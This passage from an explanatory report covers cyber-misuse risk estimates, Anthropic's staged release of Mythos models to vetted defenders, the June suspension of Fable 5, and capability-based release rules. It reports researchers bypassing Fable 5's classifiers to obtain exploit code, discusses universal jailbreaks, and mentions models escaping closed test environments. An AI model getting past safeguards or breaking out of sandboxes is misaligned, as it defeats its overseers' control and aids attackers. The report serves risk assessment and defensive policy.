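Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. A second reason, according to Murray and colleagues, is that the baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of very high values, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrow, symmetrical ones. Suppose an attack without AI has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $50 million, for an average of $5.9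 million. If an estimator says the same attack with AI will cost between $1 million and $2 million, the average falls to about $1.5 million. The estimator may have meant that attacks would get slightly worse, but the average falls because the new range leaves out the $50 million case.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

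When Claude estimated the same ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities compounds these differences, so the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. The eight scenarios that relied on Claude may therefore understate the risk.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack defenders should work on first. They also held defences constant and assumed that no safeguards kept attackers from using the AI's full capabilities. A developer with working safeguards would have to multiply the results by the chance that an attacker gets past them. The AI in the study is also out of date. By July 2026, leading models were solving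 about 93% of Cybench, compared with 55% in SaferAI's estimates for the best AI at the time.

### An estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues included the release condition in their July 2026 proposal for common thresholds. They start from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this cost among ten pathways, from phishing to attacks on whole countries, and estimate how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add to each.

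For example, in the row for ransomware attacks on large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. The AI model is assumed to lead to 10% more attempts, or 5,000. These extra attempts are given a 60% success rate because Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in six out of ten runs. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Over all ten pathways, public access adds $67.9 billion.

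This calculation covers only the extra attempts and leaves out any help the model gives to attackers who were already active, which the full formula includes. In the invented example, the same omission would lower the estimate from $160 million to $60 million. If existing attackers also reached a 60% success rate, the ransomware row would come to $32 billion. The same change to the six pathways where the model raises the success rate would increase their combined total from about $68 billion to about $164 billion. The larger total is a high estimate because not every criminal would switch to the new model.

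Anterola and colleagues then apply exposure multipliers:

| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | Added harm per year | Range if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
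| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Internal use | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

A multiplier can vary with the type of attacker. Vetting would exclude almost all unskilled criminals, but a state's intelligence service can pose as a legitimate customer through a front company. The multiplier for vetted users is therefore 90 times as high for the most capable attackers as for the least capable. In principle, the assessor builds each multiplier from the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how many requests they can make and how often they escape detection, then adds an allowance for leaks and theft.

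Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their multipliers are guesses. Their estimate of harm is twice as high for downloadable weights as for public access only because they chose a multiplier of 2. The table therefore shows what follows from their beliefs about access, but it is not evidence for those beliefs.

The estimate is more useful for working out how far exposure must fall to keep harm below a given level. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference point, a figure taken from a Californian law on advanced AI. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. An auditor could then investigate whether the identity checks and monitoring come close to preventing that much misuse. The comparison with the law is loose because the law concerns $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while most of the estimated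 harm comes from many small frauds.

Anterola and colleagues also assume that the model doesn't help defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, where they believe defensive AI is most advanced. If defenders used AI to prevent half of the added harm from these crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and preventing all of it would leave about $18 billion.

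### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply the formula to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but stopped before producing a number. For cybercrime, researchers can compare every part of the formula with records of real attacks and correct bad estimates. The modern rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero, so nobody has observed how often the whole process succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

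Tests of AI models do not fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, that researchers outside a single company have validated, and that current models have not yet mastered. The written tests largely miss the later, practical stages.

An attack that requires every stage to succeed can be no more likely to succeed than its hardest stage. If planning has a 50% chance of success and a later stage has a 1% chance, perfect advice on planning still leaves the overall chance at 1% or less. The overall chance stays that low only while the later stage stays hard, and laboratory automation may turn practical obstacles into problems that AI can solve. Some stages can also be passed by several routes, so an estimate for one route understates the chance of passing them.

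Experts could still estimate each stage, as Anterola and colleagues recommend. But there are no attacks to compare their estimates with, so these would remain opinions. Multiplying six of them would give a casualty figure that looked like the cybercrime estimate but rested on far less evidence.

### When a grid is better, and how it misleads

An assessor who lacks the numbers can instead place each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, as the Met Office does for storms. Filling in a grid takes an afternoon rather than months, and people without statistical training can do it. A grid works well for sorting a long list of risks or giving the public a quick warning.

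Ranks are also enough for some decisions about AI. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts individual requests into ordered categories, for example by how much of an attack the model would carry out. Scanning code for security flaws is a minimal contribution, writing an attack for each flaw is a meaningful one, and finding victims and running the attack as well is close to full automation. A developer can decide which categories to refuse without knowing whether one is three times or 300 times as dangerous as another.

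Problems start when someone does arithmetic with the ranks. Suppose that an assessor scores three invented risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for harm, and multiplies the scores:

| Risk in one year | Likelihood | Harm | Score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fraud | 90% (rank 5) | $10,000 (rank 1) | 5 | $9,000 |
| Break-in | 30% (rank 3) | $1 million (rank 3) | 9 | $300,000 |
| Disaster | 1% (rank 1) | $100 million (rank 5) | 5 | $1 million |

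The disaster has the highest expected harm, but it gets the same score as the small fraud and a lower one than the break-in. Each rank of harm is at least ten times as severe as the one below it, but its score is only one point higher. A colour scheme based on the scores would make the disaster look like a routine problem.

A grid can put risks in the wrong order even without multiplication. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes two fuel leaks rated on a grid from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. An assessor could underrate frequent AI-assisted frauds in the same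 way by judging the harm of each fraud separately.

Borderline cases are also hard to rank. Krisper points to a car-safety standard with one category for situations that occur a few times a year and another for those that occur at least once a month. A situation that occurs six times a year doesn't clearly belong in either, yet a borderline choice can halve the work needed to develop a part.

People also avoid the ends of a scale. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009), a blog post, summarises an analysis by the risk writer Douglas Hubbard, who found that 75% of answers on a five-point scale are 3 or 4. As a result, very different risks get similar scores. The researcher Tony Cox showed that a grid can rank risks worse than chance when the likely ones are mild and the severe ones unlikely. The same post notes that this pattern is common. AI misuse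 seems to fit it, with many small frauds and very few disasters.

A grid of likelihood and impact is a reasonable choice when nobody can support a number, provided that readers can see the two ratings separately. Krisper concludes that assessors should avoid grids and estimate quantities instead, but in cases such as biological weapons those quantities would be mostly invented. A number is better for choosing between vetted and public access, because the developer needs to know how much harm the restriction would prevent.

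### Factors that rise together

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the factors depend on one another. If a model makes an attack more likely to succeed, more people may attempt it. Suppose that the invented model has an equal chance of being weak or strong in criminal hands:

| | Attempts | Success rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10,000 | 2% | $200 million |
| Strong | 14,000 | 4% | $560 million |
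| Average | 12,000 | 3% | $380 million |

The average attempts and success rate are the same as before, and multiplying them still gives $360 million. But the average harm is $380 million, so the model adds $180 million of harm instead of $160 million. The product of the averages is too low because the extra attempts come in the same cases as the higher success rate.

SaferAI accounts for some of the dependence between estimates. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, and each run of the simulation uses one expert's numbers throughout, so a pessimist's high figures are combined with each other. But Murray and colleagues do not model how a higher chance of success would attract more attackers. An assessor could add a shared cause that affects several numbers, such as attackers' skill, but would have to estimate more relationships with little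 data.

Pathways can overlap. A criminal may steal a password by phishing and sell it to a ransomware gang. If the assessor counts the ransom under both phishing and ransomware, the total is too high. Anterola and colleagues add their pathways as if they were separate, and suggest that a better version would trace each attack to its final outcome.

### Rare, very large losses

An average can also hide how the losses are distributed. In the invented example, each success cost $1 million. If instead 999 successes in 1,000 cost $500,000 and the other cost $500 million, the average would still be almost exactly $1 million, and the formula would give the same $160 million of added harm.

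Without the model, there are 200 successes a year and an 18% chance of at least one $500 million loss. With the model, there are 360 successes and a 30% chance. In the other 70% of years, the total loss with the model is about $180 million, half the forecast of $360 million, so anyone who checked the forecast against one of those years would think it was too high.

A small share of cyberattacks seems to cause a disproportionate share of the harm, as Linder and colleagues note. In Anterola and colleagues' baseline, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 belongs to the six most serious pathways, but those pathways account for 48% of the cost. The researchers chose these figures to match the world total, so the figures illustrate the pattern but don't prove it.

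Experts find extreme losses hard to estimate. SaferAI asked them for a best guess and a plausible range for the average, and their answers can leave out a loss that might happen once in 50 years. Murray and colleagues recommend estimating extreme losses separately and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. In the example, a developer might accept $160 million a year in small losses but not a rise in the chance of a disaster from 18% to 30%.

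### How far to trust the number

Anterola and colleagues give their total to the nearest $10 million, although the baseline could be wrong by a factor of five in one direction and two in the other. They also estimate how often a model completes the ransomware attack in two ways, getting 60% from the simulated attack and 8.4% from multiplying the chances of the separate steps. They use the 60% figure without resolving the disagreement. With the 8.4% figure, the extra attempts would add $1.7 billion on that pathway instead of $12 billion.

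Supporters of numerical estimates reply that such disagreements are visible only because someone wrote the figures down. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that a model will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if an assessor predicts a tenfold increase and nothing happens, something in the calculation is wrong. This argument is good for large effects but weaker for the $67.9 billion, which is an increase of about 14% in a total that nobody knows to within a factor of two. To check an effect of that size, researchers would need narrower records, such as insurance claims for ransomware.

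Some conclusions hold even when the inputs are poor. Anterola and colleagues are confident only that public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds more than $1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, because this holds across the whole range of baselines. This threshold is low, since with a baseline of $500 billion, a model exceeds it by increasing the cost by more than 0.2%.

An assessor can make the same check before using an estimate. Suppose the developer in the invented example will accept no more than $50 million a year in added harm. Depending on what a successful attack costs, downloadable weights add between $96 million and $1.28 billion, so they exceed the limit even at the low end. Vetted access adds between $4.8 million and $64 million, which could fall on either side of the limit, so the developer needs better data on victims' losses to tell whether that release is acceptable.

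## Choosing who gets access, with what safeguards and when

The harm a release adds can change within months, because defenders fix their software and rivals release similar models. A developer therefore has to choose how long each restriction should last as well as who gets access.

### Four options

| Option | Effect on risk | How long the effect lasts | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
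| Wait | Keeps exposure close to zero | Until a rival releases a similar model or someone steals this one | Nobody outside the company can use the model, including defenders |
| Vetted users first | Keeps exposure low while defenders reduce vulnerability | Low exposure ends when similar models spread, but repairs remain useful | Paperwork, and exclusion for anyone who does not qualify |
| Public release with safeguards | Many people use the model, but filters keep most attackers from its dangerous abilities | Until attackers find a reliable way round the filters | Blocked requests that were harmless, and less privacy |
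| Full release | Raises exposure at once, though every defender also gets the full model | Permanently, if people can download the weights | No restrictions, but better-equipped attackers |

The invented model that adds $160 million a year in harm under public access shows how the options compare over time. Suppose a rival will offer an equally capable model to the public in four months, whatever the developer does. This is the added harm over the first year from both companies' models, in millions of dollars:

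| Choice for the first four months | Months 1–4 | Months 5–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | 53 | 107 | 160 |
| Wait | 0 | 107 | 107 |
| Vetted users, who finish half their repairs | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Vetted users, who finish all their repairs | 5 | 43 | 48 |

Waiting saves $53 million but has no further benefit after that. Vetted access causes $5 million of harm in the first four months but saves up to $64 million afterwards, because the repairs also protect people against the rival's model. Waiting would be better if defenders had little to repair, or if a vetted user was likely to leak the model.

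### Why Mythos Preview went to defenders first

Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the problem.

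According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It still had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon. On 7 April 2026 it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

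The programme could protect many people outside the partner organisations. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update benefits, including those with no access to Mythos. Anthropic could therefore reduce vulnerability widely while giving access to only about 50 organisations, provided that the partners fixed the flaws they found.

### Finding flaws outran fixing them

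The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were high or critical.

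Anthropic had by then reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). Some of the delay was normal, because the security industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw and the programme was only six weeks old. Anthropic also thought its count missed some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them.

But the company accepted that there was a real bottleneck. A model can search thousands of files without stopping, but a person has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, must then design a fix that doesn't break anything else. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

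Companies fixed flaws in their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a publicly available model at the time, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could assign paid staff to the work and did not have to persuade a stranger that the flaw was real.

The open-source backlog was still there in the autumn. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which covers flaws of every severity that its models have found. On 2 November it stood as follows:

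| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. The 14% in May covered only serious flaws, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they are no evidence that repairs were catching up.

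If maintainers made all 629 patches after the April launch, they averaged about 21 a week. At that rate, they would need about four years to clear the backlog of 4,458. The true time should be shorter, since many reports were recent and some will turn out to be false alarms or too minor to fix. Even so, few people expect attackers to take that long to get a similar model.

Patches matter more than findings because finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until someone fixes it, and reports of the flaw can leak. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, though a slow one, and adds that a released patch may not be widely installed. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw would let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The maintainers have fixed it, but a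 device stays vulnerable until its owner or manufacturer installs the new version.

A patch can help attackers for a while, because they can use it to find the flaw it fixes. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for a publicly known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. By convention, security researchers wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw. If attackers can work out those details in half an hour, the delay protects users much less than it used to.

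### One model, two products

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) stated that a public release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

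Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted defenders. In Fable 5, classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, whose reply may not be what the user needed.

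Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that if an attacker finds a small gap, the request that gets through is more likely to be one of these than a dangerous one. The classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The rate varies widely between users, and a professional network tester may trigger the classifiers every day while a novelist may never do so.

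The change of position within a week looks abrupt, and critics could fairly ask what new facts justified it. Anthropic's defence is that it had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, and that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Its June plan had also called for safeguards to be both strong and precise, but Fable 5's were imprecise, though strong, so the earlier release meant more blocked requests for legitimate users.

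### The June suspension

The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold both models from foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company believed the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models identified the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

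If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials may have worried that a narrow bypass would lead to a wider one. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

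The government lifted the order on 30 June and public access returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. Defenders had also lost access, and some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners at the end of the month. The episode also showed that a developer needs to know who belongs to a group of users to withdraw a model from that group alone.

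### Vetted access in December 2026

In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing and a smaller scheme with a single programme that has three tiers. All three include Mythos. As of December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, checking flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank networks |
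| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants must prove their identity, and most must let Anthropic keep records of their use so it can look for abuse. They must also protect their accounts, because a criminal who steals a vetted user's login gets that user's access. For example, organisations in the two higher tiers must carry out background checks on staff. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, and existing Glasswing members move into that tier.

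Defenders can also benefit without using the model directly. Since August, business customers have been able to run Mythos scans through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because the customer cannot ask the model to write an attack. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so this method's safety depends partly on whether customers scan only code they own.

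Kovacs (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, that the new version was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of closed test environments. Vetted users pay $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) they send to Mythos 5.2, down from $25 for Mythos Preview. The public version, Fable 5.2, is again the same model with more safeguards.

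Anthropic's public models have also caught up with its earlier restricted ones. On a test of cyberattack skills, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% without its safeguards, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, so protecting the public from misuse of such abilities now depends on those safeguards rather than on limiting access to vetted users.

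OpenAI reached a similar arrangement by relaxing limits for vetted users. In April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer of their requests for help with security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme later offered vetted defenders both GPT-5.5 with some limits relaxed, which OpenAI recommends for most teams, and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber.

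The main difference was that Anthropic first kept its strongest model from the public and then widened access, whereas OpenAI relaxed limits for some users of a model that was already public. Both now also reach defenders through other companies' products. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security firms use GPT-5.5 in services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A small hospital that can afford such a service doesn't have to apply for access itself.

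### Did the head start reduce harm?

Partners repaired flaws that criminals could otherwise have used. In at least one case, Mythos Preview also prevented harm directly, by helping a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But nobody knows how many attacks the repairs prevented. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare break-ins through software that partners had scanned with break-ins through similar, unscanned software.

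Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), and the company thinks the true figure is at least five times higher. Yet when it announced a new security programme in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The programme sends engineers to work with the operators of power grids and water systems, and offers free scans to open-source projects. The engineers address the shortage of people more directly than the scans do.

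Outsiders had trouble checking the early claims. VulnCheck, a security company, complained in June that Anthropic's public count of repaired flaws had stayed at 27 for nearly three weeks. That objection is somewhat weaker now that public catalogues of software flaws list many of the findings. The secrecy also had a good reason, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would have helped attackers.

Many defenders had to wait for access. The first 50 or so partners were mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly got access only in June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations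 "barely moves the needle for the industry".

Boehm's criticism is right about software that an organisation writes or sets up for itself. If a clinic has left its patient database open to the internet, a fix from Microsoft won't protect it. For widely used software, Anthropic has the better argument, because most of the partners it added in June maintain systems whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing large suppliers first was a sensible use of limited access. Leaving out foreign public agencies for two months is harder to justify, since they could have warned organisations that Anthropic didn't reach.

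The company also gained commercially. Boehm thought the public release was partly a race to be first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that AI companies now help decide which security firms can use the best tools, and therefore which can compete. The vetting rules tend to favour established firms. For example, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers to get Red Team Access.

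Those rules also make it harder for a criminal to register a company and get an attack tool within days, so some unfairness to newcomers is unavoidable. The larger problem is that the developer writes the rules, judges the applications and sells the product. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this kind of work. Such a body could also hear appeals from defenders rejected by a company.

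Rivals caught up quickly, though it is hard to say exactly when. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the end of that month the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The request suggests that officials saw a similar danger in a second company's model less than three months after Glasswing began, but it doesn't establish how capable that model was.

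Evidence about downloadable models is weaker. Kimi K2.7, a predecessor of the downloadable Kimi K3, could reproduce what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. This means one part of an attacker's work no longer required a restricted model. But the task was routine security work, so the result does not show that Kimi had reached the level of Mythos.

On balance, giving defenders the model first was better than releasing it to everyone in April, when Anthropic had no adequate filters and partners were each finding hundreds of serious flaws. It was probably also better than keeping the model inside the company, since rivals would have caught up anyway. The weakest part of the plan was repair, because Anthropic gave its partners a powerful way to find flaws before anyone had arranged for enough people to fix them.

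### Setting the timetable

A developer planning a staged release needs to estimate how long defenders will have before attackers get similar abilities. This lead time ends when someone first releases a comparable model without effective safeguards, or when a thief obtains one. A rival's restricted release does not end it. The estimate should be a range, such as Anthropic's six to 12 months, and the cautious choice is to plan for the shorter figure.

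The developer then estimates how long defenders need to find, verify and patch flaws, and how long users take to install the patches. Suppose an open-source project has 12 serious flaws and one maintainer who fixes them one at a time. At two weeks each, the work takes 24 weeks. If attackers get a similar model after 26 weeks, users have two weeks to install the last patch, which is too little time for many hospitals and factories.

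The developer could pay for a second maintainer, which could cut the repair time to 12 weeks and leave users 14 weeks to install the last patch. That would help as much as a 12-week delay in the rival's release, which the developer cannot control. Paying for model use is less certain to help. Anthropic's fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security lets projects generate more patches, but a person still has to review them.

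If defenders cannot fix every flaw in time, they can start with those that are easiest to reach from the internet and would do the most damage. Measures that do not depend on any single patch also help, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Many organisations will need such measures while they wait for patches, since CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security groups that concluded organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

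The release plan should change with the state of the defences, much as the rainfall that triggers a flash-flood warning depends on how wet the ground already is (Anthropic does not make this comparison). A developer can name in advance the events that would reopen the decision:

| Event | What has changed | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a way round the filters that unlocks many dangerous abilities | Exposure has risen sharply | Suspend the affected abilities for the public and keep vetted access open |
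| Another company releases a similar model without effective safeguards | Holding the model back protects fewer people | Give more defenders access at once |
| Maintainers have patched fewer than half of the serious flaws after 90 days | Vulnerability is falling too slowly | Postpone wider access or pay for more repair work |
| An attacker gets hold of a vetted account | Vetting works less well than expected | Close the account and check similar ones |
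| A new version or tool raises the model's test scores | The hazard has grown | Repeat the estimate before release |
| Most users have installed the important patches | Vulnerability has fallen | Relax some limits |

The "half after 90 days" is only an example, but a number like this makes it harder for a company under commercial pressure to decide afterwards that progress was good enough. If the second and third events happen together, the developer should widen defenders' access even though repairs are late, because attackers will have a similar model either way.

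The first event needs a way to tell a serious bypass from a minor one, which neither Anthropic nor the government had agreed on in June. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring each bypass on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

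By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would have scored low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same work and the technique unlocked only a narrow ability. Officials who disagreed could have disputed a particular score and asked for a check by an outside tester, which would be needed because a developer has a reason to score every bypass of its own product low.

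## When capability alone should trigger action

A staged release depends on forecasts of who will get the model and how fast defenders can repair their software. For some abilities, a developer has no sound basis for these forecasts or no time to make them. It could instead act as soon as tests show that the model has the ability, regardless of how it plans to release the model.

### The case for acting on capability

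Exposure can change faster than any other part of an estimate. A developer may intend to give a model to 400 vetted people, but a thief who copies the weights can post them publicly the same night. An assessor can try to include the chance of theft in the estimate. In the invented example where vetted access adds $16 million of harm a year and downloadable weights add $320 million, a 5% chance of theft on the first day raises the expected harm from vetted access to about $31 million. But nobody has the records to work out whether 5% is right.

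Under a capability rule, the developer guards the weights because of what the model can do, even if only a few people are meant to use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes this approach to chemical and biological weapons. If a leading developer's model could help someone make these weapons, the policy recommends that the developer present a strong argument that neither normal use nor theft of the weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

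Some harms are also permanent. Airlines and nuclear plants became safer partly because engineers learned from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this may not work for AI, because a biological attack or a loss of control over AI systems could be global or irreversible. Restricting a harmless model is therefore a less serious mistake than publishing the weights of a dangerous one, because a developer can later lift the restriction but cannot take back the weights.

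The worst harms have the fewest precedents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that estimates of their risk then have to rely on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable than data. Neither companies nor governments can make a full estimate alone, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and weak points in society.

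A developer also has a motive to choose assumptions that allow a release. Suppose the limit is one death a year and a fair estimate would be 100, but three of the numbers multiplied to get that estimate could each defensibly be five times lower. A developer that uses the lowest defensible value each time divides the estimate by 125 and reports 0.8 deaths, just under the limit, without making any single assumption that looks dishonest. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors could estimate each step, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the total.

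Even an honest estimate can depend on a safeguard that has failed without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for 11 months. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low".

Capability tests require judgement too. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like. A developer can also choose an easy test, or stop too early in trying to get the model's best performance. A capability rule still involves fewer judgements than a rule based on deployment impact, and an outside tester with access to the model can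 repeat the test.

### The case for context

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials.

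That argument is stronger for benefits than for attacks, because a criminal does not have to wait for an institution such as a hospital to change its procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For misuse, they argue instead that defenders can use the same abilities and that society can prepare.

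The main example is software that finds flaws in other programs automatically, for instance by feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. Such tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. They came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. A rule restricting any tool that finds flaws better than human experts do would have kept these tools from the people who gained most from them.

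Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. It can mean paying experts to find flaws in school and hospital systems, or checking orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. These measures help regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, or whether they use one at all.

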